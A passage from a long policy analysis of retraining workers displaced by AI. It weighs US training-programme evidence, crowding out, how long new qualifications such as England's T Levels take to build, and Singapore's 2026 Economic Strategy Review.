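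The paper calls these occupations "AI-intensive" only because AI could do many of their tasks. The most exposed fifth includes cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives. The study therefore doesn't show whether a laid-off clerk should retrain as a machine-learning engineer. It is more relevant to a clerk choosing between another office job and, say, nursing.

Hyman and colleagues also estimate that between 25% and 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them and train tend to move into work that is better paid and more exposed to AI. Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, ranked highest. But paralegals often became insurance claims clerks, whom the researchers describe as presumably replaceable by machines, so they may soon have to retrain again. Customer service representatives ranked near the bottom because they tended to become truck drivers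 or movers, though those jobs may be safer.

The earnings gains came mostly from the last few years of the data, when employers had the most trouble filling vacancies. Harvard Gazette (2025) reported a positive impact "across the board", which is true of the averages for each group of workers but leaves out the differences between years. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally turn down. Their result conflicts with *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), a review of over 200 studies, which found tentative evidence that programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

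If Hyman and colleagues are right, their results are less encouraging for AI displacement than they first appear. Layoffs large enough to require a national retraining effort would probably also leave employers with plenty of applicants, so the returns to training could fall just as more people needed it.

Only 22% of the training records included full occupation codes, and after further exclusions the economists could match 108,215 training periods, about 6% of the total. They found that people with and without codes were broadly similar. The average trainee had earned around $40,000 a year. The records end in 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, so for most years the exposure scores reflect older kinds of office automation.

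Selection bias is a bigger worry, because the records don't show how motivated people were. The gain of roughly $5,900 a year is several times what randomised trials usually find. Mathematica's trial of training vouchers doesn't rule out a gain that large, though, because so many people without vouchers also took courses.

### Higher pay in similar jobs

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), Julian Jacobs and Jordan Canedy studied whether WIOA moved people into work that was less likely to be automated. Jacobs, who also wrote *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Canedy works at the Forecasting Research Institute. They compiled data on about 23 million periods of participation from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% of participants received training, while the rest received help such as job matching and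 careers advice.

Jacobs and Canedy scored people's outcomes on a "Retrainability Index" from −1 to 1, with 0 for no change. Half the score comes from the change in pay, a quarter from the change in how much routine mental work the person's job involves, and a quarter from the change in routine physical work. Routine tasks, such as copying figures from one form to another, follow set rules and were easy to automate with earlier computers and machines.

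If someone returns to work in a job as routine as their old one but with higher pay, and the pay rise scores 0.4, the index is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. This counts as an improvement even though the new job is no harder to automate.

The median score was 0.01, so the typical person's position hardly changed. Among participants with adequate records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Of the people who received training, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work, compared with about 22% of people without training, and 29% moved to jobs with less routine physical work. The gap of about 17 percentage points in moves away from routine mental work is substantial, though Jacobs and Canedy call it a slight increase. People chose whether to train, so the training may not have caused the difference.

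The pay rises are also less impressive than they look. Jacobs and Canedy think much of the apparent gain is recovery from a fall in pay before training, which economists call an "Ashenfelter dip". Trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before they joined, and many people enrol when their earnings are unusually low. For example, a warehouse worker who normally earns $7,000 a quarter might enrol after her hours are cut and her pay falls to $4,000. If she is earning $7,000 again a few months after the course, her record shows a 75% pay rise, all of which might have happened without the course.

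Hyman and colleagues' method handles this problem better because it compares trainees with people who had similar earnings before the programme. If both groups would have recovered anyway, the recovery cancels out, but not if the trainees' setback was temporary and their matches' was permanent.

Missing data probably make the average index score too high. People get a score only if they have a recorded job and wage both before and after the programme, so those who stayed unemployed are left out. In the random tenth of the records that Jacobs and Canedy used to describe the occupation-level index, only 22,972 periods, or about 1%, had a score. This part of the paper therefore has much less evidence behind it than the total of 23 million records suggests.

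The index also measures risk by how routine a job is, which differs from how exposed it is to AI. A data-entry clerk who becomes a copywriter would score well for moving to less routine work, but may be more exposed to language models than before. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this. They chose routine work because AI had barely affected jobs in the years they studied, and because exposure scores don't separate the jobs AI helps from the jobs it replaces. Their choice is sensible for judging how WIOA handled earlier automation, but it leaves open how WIOA would handle AI.

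Apprentices had the highest rate of good outcomes. That fits the earlier trials of programmes with close links to employers, but firms choose their apprentices, so the same doubt about selection applies. A person's previous occupation and industry were the best predictors of success, followed by the local board running the programme. A statistical model using all the information in the records correctly predicted whether someone's score would be positive only 72% of the time, compared with 60% for guessing that everyone would improve.

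### The average of 56 trials

Randomised trials avoid most of these selection problems. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, pooled the results of 56 randomised US studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect. They also considered experiments from Europe. According to Work Shift, an education and employment news site, Anthropic's model Claude Opus extracted the results from the studies.

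Anthropic reports that the offer of a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift's account of the full report gives lower averages of about 2 points and $800. The difference may depend on how long after training the effects are measured. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written digest of the report, puts the employment effect at 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five.

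Other reviews suggest that Anthropic's figures are about right. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), from the Inter-American Development Bank, covered 40 programmes for unemployed workers and found that they raised the chance of finding a job by an average of 2.6 percentage points. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) collected 668 estimates from 102 trials of training and other job programmes. Only a third of the estimates were positive and statistically significant, although many trials are too small to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

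The people in the American trials were mostly young or on low incomes. They trained for an average of six months for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. The review left out apprenticeships and community college courses, which might have better results. It offers little evidence about laid-off accountants or lawyers, and Roodman and Massenkoff warn that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to regain their old incomes. They suggest considering help like Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who can show that they lost their jobs to AI, partly because such help gives them time to recover. Proving that AI was the cause would be difficult, as it is for jobs lost to trade.

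### What an extra job costs

Offering training to a million people at $13,000 each would cost $13 billion. If this raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points, 20,000 to 30,000 more people would be in work. At the midpoint of 25,000, the cost would be $520,000 for each additional worker.

The 25,000 additional workers are only one of the benefits, though retraining looks like very poor value judged on that alone. The million people together also earn about $1 billion more a year. If all of that went to the additional workers, each would be earning $40,000 a year, which is more than most people in these trials were likely to make. So some of the gain has probably gone to people who would have had a job anyway, through better pay or longer hours.

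The government pays the $13,000 once, while the extra $1,000 in earnings can recur every year, so it would take 13 years for the gains to match the cost. Economists usually give less weight to money that arrives later, and at a discount rate of 3% a year it would take 17 years. A 30-year-old has plenty of working years left for that. The Stochastic Parrot gives the report's estimate of discounted lifetime earnings gains from ordinary training programmes as $14,146, slightly more than the cost.

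Anthropic also reports that the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. This changes who pays for the programme but doesn't add to the gain from higher earnings. Suppose the government spends $13,000 on a trainee who then earns an extra $14,000 over a lifetime, and it gets $7,000 of that back. The government is $6,000 out of pocket and the trainee is $7,000 better off, a net gain of $1,000.

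The result depends heavily on how long the gains last. If they stopped after five years, the $13,000 offer would have raised earnings by only about $5,000. It also depends on the worker's age, since a 55-year-old who retires at 65 has ten years to benefit.

A programme can break even and still be far too small for the problem. The worker in the earlier illustration, who lost $15,000 a year, would recover one-fifteenth of the loss from a gain of $1,000. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so cutting unemployment by one percentage point means getting another 1.7 million into work. If every million offers put 25,000 more people into work, that would take 68 million offers and nearly $900 billion. According to the full report, as quoted by Work Shift, the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

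### Crowding out

These sums assume that a programme would work as well for a million people as it did in a trial. *What Works at Scale?*, a review of recent trials, found that most tested small programmes in large cities, with participants who were not a random sample of the people who might need help. Work Shift reports that large programmes have done poorly, and gives the example of Job Corps, a federal scheme for young people.

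Graduates of an expanded programme may also take jobs that other people would have filled, which economists call crowding out. An ordinary trial can't detect this, and if the people who miss out are in the control group, their lost jobs add to the programme's measured benefit.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 jobseekers in one town, half of whom get help from a new scheme:

| | In work without the scheme | In work with the scheme |
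|---|---|---|
| 500 people offered help | 200 | 220 |
| 500 people not offered help | 200 | 190 |
| All 1,000 | 400 | 410 |

An ordinary trial would find 44% of the first group in work and 38% of the second, and report a gain of 6 percentage points, or 30 extra people in work. But only 10 more people in the town have jobs. To measure that smaller effect, researchers need to compare the town with places that have no scheme.

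In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested job-placement help for young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets in France. One lottery decided what share of eligible people in each area would be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), and a second picked the individuals. This let the economists see how people without an offer fared when many of their competitors had one.

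After eight months, jobseekers who were offered the scheme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain did not last, and part of it came at the expense of jobseekers who were not offered the scheme. This crowding out was worse where jobs were scarce. The economists concluded that the scheme had very little net benefit.

If crowding out accounted for half of the employment gain in the American trials, the cost of each additional worker would double to just over $1 million. The true fraction is unknown and probably varies with the type of training. The French scheme helped people find vacancies but didn't teach them new skills. By contrast, a course that qualifies someone as a nurse may fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and firms may create more jobs when they can find skilled people to do them. Crowding out is more likely when a course only makes one applicant for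 an office job more attractive than another.

### A queue for retraining

Displaced workers can also compete for places on courses and for the time of teachers and advisers. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, November 2026) models what happens when AI displaces the same number of people over a shorter period, with the eventual amount of automation unchanged.

In the model, the number of people who complete their move to new work each year is

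Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of displaced workers still searching or retraining, Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. Suppose the limit is 100,000 people a year and the move takes an average of one year without a queue, so ρ is 1. With 50,000 people in the system, about 39,000 finish in a year, and at that rate the average person takes 15 months. With 200,000, about 86,000 finish and the average person takes 28 months. There are four times as many people waiting, but only about twice as many get through.

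As the wait gets longer, some people give up and leave the labour force for early retirement or disability benefits. Pay in the jobs they hoped to get also falls temporarily because so many retrained workers arrive at once. In the main scenario, AI adoption takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. The faster pace raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8% to 26%.

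Faster adoption also brings higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that full adoption would have to raise productivity by 12% to make up for the output lost in the transition. The figure falls to 7.2% when the calculation includes the value of the free time gained by people who stop working.

A firm that automates has no reason to consider that its former employees lengthen the queue for everyone else. At the peak of the slower transition, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Automating earlier can therefore be profitable for a firm but harmful overall.

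The 8% comes from survey data on displaced workers, but the 26% follows from the model's assumptions. The most important is that the system's capacity stays fixed at the level needed for the busiest year of the slower transition, although governments could expand it given time. The model also sends every displaced worker through the same bottleneck, whereas most people who lose a job find another without taking a public training course. A shortage of vacancies, rather than of course places, would hold them up. The model gives good reason to think that speed matters, but the 18-point rise in people leaving work shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

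### Expanding better programmes

Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding a leading retraining programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. The expanded programme could be worthwhile even if it were much less effective than the best sector programmes. If it cost $13,000 a person and raised earnings by only $3,000 a year, the gains would exceed the cost in less than five years.

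Funders could also find out more quickly which sites are working. Chetty and colleagues report that their method of estimating earnings gains from tax records has a typical error 60% smaller than that of older statistical methods. A government could use it to compare sites each year and move money towards the more effective ones, without running a new trial in every city.

There is some evidence that training systems can grow fast. In a paper described by Work Shift, Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, points out that France more than doubled its apprenticeships to 1 million in five years, with a large subsidy for each one, though that figure counts only enrolments. Lipson warns that governments may pay for training that would have happened anyway, and that training alone can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

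Sector programmes would be harder to expand than apprenticeship subsidies. Roodman and Massenkoff note that providers' links with employers can take years to build, which is a strong reason to start a large test now. Even if AI displaces few people, the test will have given low-income workers better training.

The test could fail, though, as many copies of good programmes have. The French design would make it much more informative. A government could offer the programme to a quarter of displaced workers in some areas and three-quarters in others, then follow both those who received an offer and those who did not. It would learn whether employers had hired more people overall or had only hired participants in place of others.

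## The time needed for new courses, qualifications and professions

A government that expands an existing programme can use courses that colleges already teach. When AI changes the work, someone first has to decide what the new job involves, write a course and find people to teach it. Displaced workers can't enrol until this is done.

### England's T Levels

England's T Levels are a well-documented example of how long a new qualification takes to introduce. They are two-year technical courses for 16- to 19-year-olds, each about the size of three A levels, including at least 45 days with an employer. The government did not design them for displaced adults and began work on them years before ChatGPT, but they went through the same stages that a new AI qualification would. The dates in the table come from *Investigation into introducing T Levels* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's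 public spending watchdog.

| Stage | Date | Time since the review |
|---|---|---|
| An independent review reports chronic skills shortages | April 2016 | – |
| The Department for Education sets up the programme | October 2016 | 6 months |
| The department commits to start dates | October 2017 | 1½ years |
| The department awards the first contracts for writing courses | 2018–19 | 2 to 3 years |
| The first students start | September 2020 | Nearly 4½ years |
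| The first students finish | Summer 2022 | Just over 6 years |
| The department expects its first official data on earnings | 2025–26 | 9 to 10 years |

Teaching took only about two of the six years between the review and the first graduates. Much of the earlier work was agreeing what to teach. Employers drew up occupational standards, which list the knowledge, skills and behaviour that each job requires. Panels of employers and educators turned these into outlines. Awarding organisations, which write courses and set exams, bid for contracts to produce the full versions. They then consulted employers again and sent the result to a government agency for approval. Some awarding organisations complained that the employers they consulted disagreed with the ones advising the agency.

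In May 2018 the official answerable for the department's spending advised waiting until 2021 to open the first courses, but the education minister insisted on 2020. The first three T Levels opened on time, though at only 41 schools and colleges, and another 13 met their target dates by 2022. Five more were one or two years late because of missing science content, slow approval by employers or trouble with contracts. The department abandoned four others before anyone could enrol.

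In 2022 the exams regulator, Ofqual, found that the awarding organisation NCFE had used question papers for its health T Level that were not fit for purpose. Ofqual made NCFE recalculate the results and, after further failures the next year, fined it £300,000. If a government shortened the checks on a new course to introduce it sooner, any mistakes would harm the first students who took it.

### Teachers, placements and students

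Once a curriculum is finished, colleges still have to find teachers, and people who know a fast-growing technical field can usually work in it instead. Department for Education research in 2024 found that many colleges were struggling to recruit T Level teachers, particularly in digital subjects and engineering. Colleges had to compete with industry, and existing staff needed new skills to teach the courses. By April 2024, a training scheme costing about £52 million had supported more than 25,500 teachers. A new AI course would probably face a worse shortage.

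Employers also had to offer placements. For a time the department paid them £1,000 for each student they took, and it now lets students do part of the placement remotely (up to half in digital subjects). Nearly all students who finished in 2024 had completed a placement. But in 2023 the department estimated, from little data, that shortages of teachers and placements could limit the whole system to about 48,000 places.

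That limit did not matter in the end, because too few students applied. In May 2021 the department expected 102,500 people to start a T Level in the 2024/25 school year, but 25,508 did. The share of pupils in the relevant school years who had heard of T Levels rose from 8% in 2019 to half in 2023, but in October 2023 the prime minister announced that a different qualification would replace them. The next government cancelled the replacement nine months later.

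Of the 10,253 students who started in 2022, 71% completed the course, and 89% of those passed. About 6,500 people therefore qualified in 2024, eight years after the review that called the skills shortages chronic.

Low enrolment also hurt the organisations that had written the courses, because most of their income came from a fee for each student. NCFE recorded a £2.5 million loss in value in its accounts, and City & Guilds chose not to bid again for two of its contracts. Under six of the eight contracts the government has since re-let, colleges will pay 26% to 149% more per student. A qualification for a new AI occupation would have the same problem, because somebody has to pay for writing it before anyone knows how many people will want it.

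Employers have been slower still to recognise T Levels. By late 2024, 166 universities and other higher education providers accepted them for at least one course. But the employers' group CBI thought the qualification had struggled to win full support from business, and the department had yet to find a reliable way to measure whether employers considered T Level graduates ready for work. The department estimates that a T Level is worth £23,000 more over a lifetime than similar qualifications, but calls this its "best judgement" because it had no earnings data at the time.

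### Attempts to go faster

England is now introducing V Levels, another set of qualifications for the same age group, on a shorter timetable. Jacqui Smith (2026), then skills minister, sent the government's decisions to Parliament's education committee on 10 March 2026. The first students will start in September 2027, according to the Education Hub's *New V Levels and post-16 qualifications explained* (2026). V Levels will therefore take 18 months from decision to first lesson, compared with nearly three years for T Levels.

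Some of the time is saved by giving colleges less time to prepare. City & Guilds' *Post-16 pathways* gives spring 2027 as the target for final course specifications, so teachers will have them for about six months at most before courses start. Most subjects will also start later than the first round. The UK government's *Post-16 pathways* schedules a fourth round of new courses for September 2030. If students take two years to complete them, the first will finish in 2032, a little over six years after the decision, which is as long as it took to produce the first T Level graduates.

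Apprenticeships can fill up faster once they are approved. The English apprenticeship in AI and automation had 500 starts within about four months, mostly by existing employees, though that doesn't include the time it took to write the standard. In the United States, Workforce Pell grants became available a year after Congress approved them, more than six times the length of an eight-week course.

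### How far AI could advance during a course

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

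If the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times during a two-year course, a roughly 100-fold increase. A student who enrolled when models could do 27-hour tasks would graduate when they could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, or around a year and a half of full-time work.

This calculation extrapolates a trend and shouldn't be treated as a forecast. A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference. If it were four months, the increase over two years would be 64-fold. Over the six years between the T Level review and the first graduates, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give a millionfold increase, but a figure extrapolated that far means little.

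AI models' progress on longer software tasks does not translate directly into other jobs. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also gave models work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

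Employers take time to adopt AI capabilities. To use AI throughout a business, a firm has to change its systems, its routines and sometimes what it sells, and it risks security failures in the process. Smaller firms often lack the money and data to do this. Singapore's Economic Strategy Review, a set of committees that reported to the government in June 2026, gives these difficulties as reasons to help companies adopt AI. Some work, such as certifying accounts or prescribing a drug, also requires a person who can accept legal responsibility for it.

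Nobody knows how much these obstacles will slow adoption. Gupta and Kumar assume it follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears its final level. They assume a growth rate between 0.25, based on McKinsey's data on companies worldwide, and about 2.1, based on a projection by the research firm Gartner for software that includes AI agents. The number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level is 4.4 divided by the growth rate, which gives about 18 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

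Suppose adoption in some occupation is halfway to its final level when a student begins a two-year course. By graduation, it would have reached 62% of that level at the lower rate, with the job still looking familiar, and 99% at the higher rate. A college has to choose what to teach without knowing which rate is closer to the truth.

The first T Level courses in digital support and digital business services began in September 2021, and ChatGPT came out during the students' second year.

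### AI assurance, a profession in the making

Training people for a new occupation takes even longer when nobody has agreed what they need to know. AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system is safe and does what it should. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the field employs 12,500 people in Britain. Firms told the government they struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and technical standards together. A practitioner named Miller says "there's no university course for this" in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published in September 2025 by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

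The government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying their methods or accrediting their firms. It decided that certifying or registering individuals had the most potential in the near term, but that setting up a regulated professional body might be premature. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires. It would look at which courses exist and whether to pay for more only after that work was done.

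The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the plan came out. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and its members include the national standards and accreditation bodies. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives it an initial term of one year, so the skills list should be ready around June 2027. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a professional register as a likely way to show who follows the code, but leaves open whether the profession will eventually rely on registration or certification. Registration would assess the skills people already have, while certification would usually follow training.

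If colleges then took 18 months to prepare a two-year course, as with the first V Levels, its first students would finish at the end of 2030, more than five years after the government's plan. A short course for experienced auditors could be ready much sooner.

There is a good argument for the delay, although it is frustrating for anyone who wants to enter the field. Experts still disagree about how to test AI systems. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. A certificate based on those tools would give employers false confidence. The related field of AI governance is also unsettled. In *AI Governance Skills Framework* (September 2026), Ashley Casovan was still asking who the field's professionals are and whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager.

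The number of jobs that assurance could provide is also very uncertain. The government thinks the assurance market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption are reduced. In the announcement of the consortium's launch, an executive at the trade association techUK predicts sixfold growth over a decade. If output per worker stayed the same, the government's figure would mean about 230,000 jobs and the executive's about 75,000. AI could reduce either number by doing more of the checking, although METR's experience with AI-designed tests suggests that people are still better at it.

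Displaced clerks will probably get few of these jobs, at least at first. The government expects its skills list to build on existing training in cybersecurity, data science, software and internal audit, so people from those fields start with an advantage.

### Shorter and more flexible qualifications

Breaking qualifications into smaller parts can reduce the wait. The Economic Strategy Review recommends more stackable credentials in Singapore, so that people can build up a qualification while they keep working. A college can also replace one outdated module without rewriting the whole course.

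Workers who stack short modules into a qualification can start sooner but often finish later. At two modules a year, a ten-module qualification takes five years, and the first modules may be out of date by the end. Employers also seem to pay little for part of a qualification. In the Singaporean study described earlier, short modules raised wages far less than a full qualification did, and the American VIDA and Ready to Work trials found no detectable earnings gain from extra credentials. But the Singaporean modules did help unemployed people find jobs. A short course may therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who urgently needs a job, but a poor one for someone hoping to recover a lost salary.

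The Review also recommends more work-study programmes, such as the diplomas at Singapore's Institute of Technical Education, which combine classes with training in a job. Employers can change what they teach at work without waiting for approval of a new curriculum. Graduates of Singapore's existing work-study scheme earn more than similar graduates, though selection by employers may explain part of the difference. The main limit is the number of employers willing to take part. England struggled to find enough employers for nine-week placements, and a work-study diploma requires far more of their time.

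The Review also proposes giving formal credit for skills that people learn at work. A bookkeeper who has run a payroll for ten years could skip the payroll module and finish sooner. Assessing those skills reliably costs money. The skills that are easiest to prove come from the old job, so they may be the ones AI has taken over. This credit will help most when the new occupation is close to the old one, as when an internal auditor moves into AI assurance.

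Employers could also drop degree requirements, which takes no training time. This helps capable people without a degree, but employers then need another way to judge them, such as an internship like Year Up's. Dropping the requirements doesn't help a displaced analyst who already has a degree.

### Learning without junior jobs

Many professionals finish their education in their first job. A junior auditor who spends two years checking invoices learns what normal accounts look like and can later spot odd ones. AI can now do much of that checking. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI would replace such routine work, but warned firms not to lose "the learning that comes from it". His government is worried about AI's effect on entry-level jobs, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026).

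BSI, Britain's national standards body, makes a similar argument in *Human by Design* (2026). Removing junior work may save money now, but firms will still need experienced people later, and people develop judgement by doing the work under a human mentor.

A firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice the damage for years. Suppose it takes eight years to train a senior auditor, and the firm stops hiring in 2026. It will have a normal supply of new seniors until 2034. If it then starts hiring juniors again, the next seniors will be ready in 2042. It could hire seniors from competitors in the meantime, unless they had all stopped hiring juniors too. Each firm has a reason to leave the training to others, because a junior it has paid to train can move to a rival.

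However, the firm might be right. If AI can do the senior auditor's work by 2034, training juniors in 2026 would have wasted their time and the firm's money. Routine work may also be a slow way to learn, and juniors with AI tools might reach difficult cases sooner. Some firms may want juniors to check AI's output instead of producing their own, but checking takes the judgement that juniors used to gain by doing the work.

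Governments have so far proposed fairly small measures. Britain has promised money for the study of junior roles mentioned earlier, and Singapore subsidises employers that take on graduates through its work-study scheme. The Economic Strategy Review suggests structured apprenticeships in early childhood education, allied health and social services, where it expects AI to disrupt fewer jobs. The apprenticeships could give young people a good start in those sectors, but they won't train future auditors or lawyers.

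A subsidy for junior posts in professions exposed to AI would address the problem more directly. It could begin quickly, because firms already know how to train juniors and nobody has to write a new curriculum. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway. The government would also have to make sure that the juniors did work they could learn from, which is much harder to check than whether they are on the payroll.

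## Singapore's plan for its role in an AI economy, 2025–2026

In August 2025 Singapore's government asked five committees of business leaders, trade unionists and community representatives to rethink the country's economic strategy. Their final report, the Economic Strategy Review of June 2026, covers which industries Singapore should attract and what should happen to people whose jobs disappear.

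The committees want agencies to plan for industries and workers together. The government hopes, for example, that AI will make highly automated factories possible, which would need more robotics engineers and equipment technicians. Under the committees' approach, the national skills agency would work with the companies to start training people before those jobs opened.

### Growth with fewer jobs

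The Review assumes that AI will let firms produce more with fewer workers, so the same economic growth will bring fewer jobs. The trade ministry expects the economy to grow 2% to 3% a year over the next decade, no faster than in the past decade.

Suppose Singapore's output grows by 2.5% a year. If output per worker grows by 1%, businesses, which employ 3.59 million people, need about 1.5% more workers, or roughly 54,000 a year. If AI raises growth in output per worker to 2.5%, employment stops growing. At 3.5%, businesses shed about 36,000 jobs a year, even though output is still growing by 2.5%.

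Singapore might cope with slower job growth better than a younger country would, because its population is ageing and its workforce is growing more slowly. But the workers who lose their jobs may not be qualified for the ones that retirees leave, since a redundant bank analyst can't simply replace a retiring nurse.

### A trusted place to use AI

The committees want Singapore to become a trusted place for companies to develop, test and use AI products. They decided against trying to build the largest AI models or host the largest data centres, because Singapore lacks the talent, resources and home market of the United States or China. The government would help companies with data, computing power and "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms test products under special rules. It would also invest in AI safety and in methods of checking AI systems.

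The government set up a National AI Council on the committees' early advice, with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as chair. The council has four "missions": advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity, which includes logistics. In each, officials and companies will choose specific problems for AI to solve on a large scale. These might resemble the problem that a separate government project is tackling in haulage. Container lorries get stuck in queues because each dispatcher plans routes without knowing conditions elsewhere. An agency is therefore pooling data from the whole industry so that AI can plan routes for all the lorries.

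This is a sensible choice for a small country, but AI companies may not employ many people there. AMI Labs, one of the Review's examples, was co-founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and expects to have about 20 staff in Singapore within a year. Other firms may benefit indirectly. A trade ministry study cited in the Review found that when firms' exposure to companies backed by the national investment agency rose by 10%, their local employment rose by 1.5% on average and local wages by 1.6%. It's unclear whether AI companies will have the same effect, since some of their products replace labour.

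Most of AI's impact on jobs will probably come from ordinary firms that adopt it. In 2024, 62% of large firms in Singapore used AI, but only 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms did. These smaller firms employ 70% of the workforce. A new programme will help 10,000 smaller firms use AI over three years. It will also teach 100,000 workers to use AI in their own fields, starting with law and accounting.

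### The decision not to hold back automation

The government is therefore subsidising technology that will put some jobs at risk. The committees accept this, arguing that holding back AI to protect existing jobs would make Singapore's firms less competitive and eventually leave workers with fewer opportunities.

The case for automation is stronger in Singapore than in most countries because manufacturing and services that sell largely to foreign customers produce about 72% of its output. A firm that keeps doing by hand what its rivals have automated could lose business quickly. The case is weaker for shops and restaurants, whose competitors are mostly local.

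The committees would steer firms towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. According to the Review, international studies suggest that with the right policies AI can improve jobs and create new ones without replacing workers on a large scale. But its only source for this is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Miracle*, a 2026 piece by Austin Lieberman, which is weak evidence for a national strategy.

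Firms that receive public support for AI would have to meet "clear expectations" about redesigning jobs, training staff and improving their prospects. If they didn't, the government would "review how such support is applied", which is much weaker than asking for the money back. The Review also doesn't define a good outcome. For example, an accounting firm could take a grant, retrain 12 of its 20 clerks as advisers and dismiss the other eight. It would have redesigned jobs, paid for training and improved the prospects of the clerks who stayed, but whether it had met the government's expectations would depend on whether the dismissals counted against it.

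Since March 2026, firms have been able to claim up to 70% of the cost of a job redesign project, to a maximum of S$150,000 per firm, according to Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site. The grant is part of a package of just over S$400 million. Even if the whole package were spent on maximum grants, it would fund only about 2,700 firms, while Singapore has about 82,000 businesses with annual revenue above S$1 million.

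### Career bridges

The committees propose "career bridges" for workers in at-risk jobs, planned routes into safer occupations that use some of the same skills. Officials would look for at-risk jobs before employers started cutting them. They would use data on skills, vacancies, pay and past job moves to find suitable alternatives, then offer workers career advice, training and an introduction to an employer.

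The Review gives the example of a data entry clerk, who enters data, files documents and runs errands. It suggests two jobs in care:

- A patient service executive registers patients, gives basic support and helps to coordinate their care.
- A community care executive plans activities for older people, supervises care teams and organises rotas.

The clerk might receive salary support while training. Training for junior jobs in community care takes up to 12 weeks, compared with two years for an English T Level.

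A patient service job is the easier move, because a clerk who is careful with records could soon learn to register patients. But registration is also clerical work, and healthcare is one of the council's four AI missions, so a hospital could automate its front desk a few years after the clerk arrived. Community care is probably safer, but the job involves managing people, which the clerk may never have done. The Review describes a woman who became a community care executive without any healthcare experience, but it doesn't mention her previous job.

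The example also leaves out pay. The committees acknowledge elsewhere that many essential jobs pay badly and offer little chance of promotion, and they want to raise wages and improve career paths. They are also concerned that almost one in four people who changed jobs in 2024 moved to a less productive industry. A clerk who left a bank to work in a care centre would probably be making such a move, though it could still be a good one for someone who would otherwise be unemployed.

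Care employers need people, and the government expects the healthcare workforce to grow by about 20% by 2030. Finding enough employers to take on beginners will be harder. The Career Conversion Programmes, which raised pay by around 6% according to the government's own evaluation, made just over 6,000 placements in 2025.

In October 2026 the government extended its mid-career training support to 140 more programmes. These prepare people for work in technology, financial services, and the maritime and offshore industry, according to CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026). Technology and finance are also among the sectors with the most worrying layoffs. They may still have vacancies for people with the right skills, but newcomers will have to compete with experienced workers who have just lost their jobs.

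### Earlier notice of retrenchments

Employers with at least ten workers must notify the government of a retrenchment (redundancy) within five working days of telling the people affected. A taskforce then offers those workers job matching, coaching and training. The committees want to shorten the five-day limit and encourage employers to give notice in advance.

A shorter limit would make little difference in a typical case. The median notice already arrives 33 days before the worker's last day, and removing the delay would add a week at most. It would matter more when employers let workers go soon after telling them. People Matters, a human resources news site, reports that employers submitted 77% of notices in 2025 at least seven days before the last day. For the other 23%, the taskforce had less than a week, if any time, to reach workers before they left.

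Notifying the government before the workers would save more time. But the trade union USE says companies worry about leaks of market-sensitive plans. The committees propose keeping the notices confidential.

The Review uses the airline Jetstar Asia as an example of what early notice can do. The company announced in June 2025 that it would close, and its union and the authorities quickly organised job matching. By 9 September, about 90% of the flight crew had found a job or got an interview, but this combined figure doesn't show how many had found work. An airline that is closing also has less reason to keep its plans secret than a bank that plans to replace back-office staff with software.

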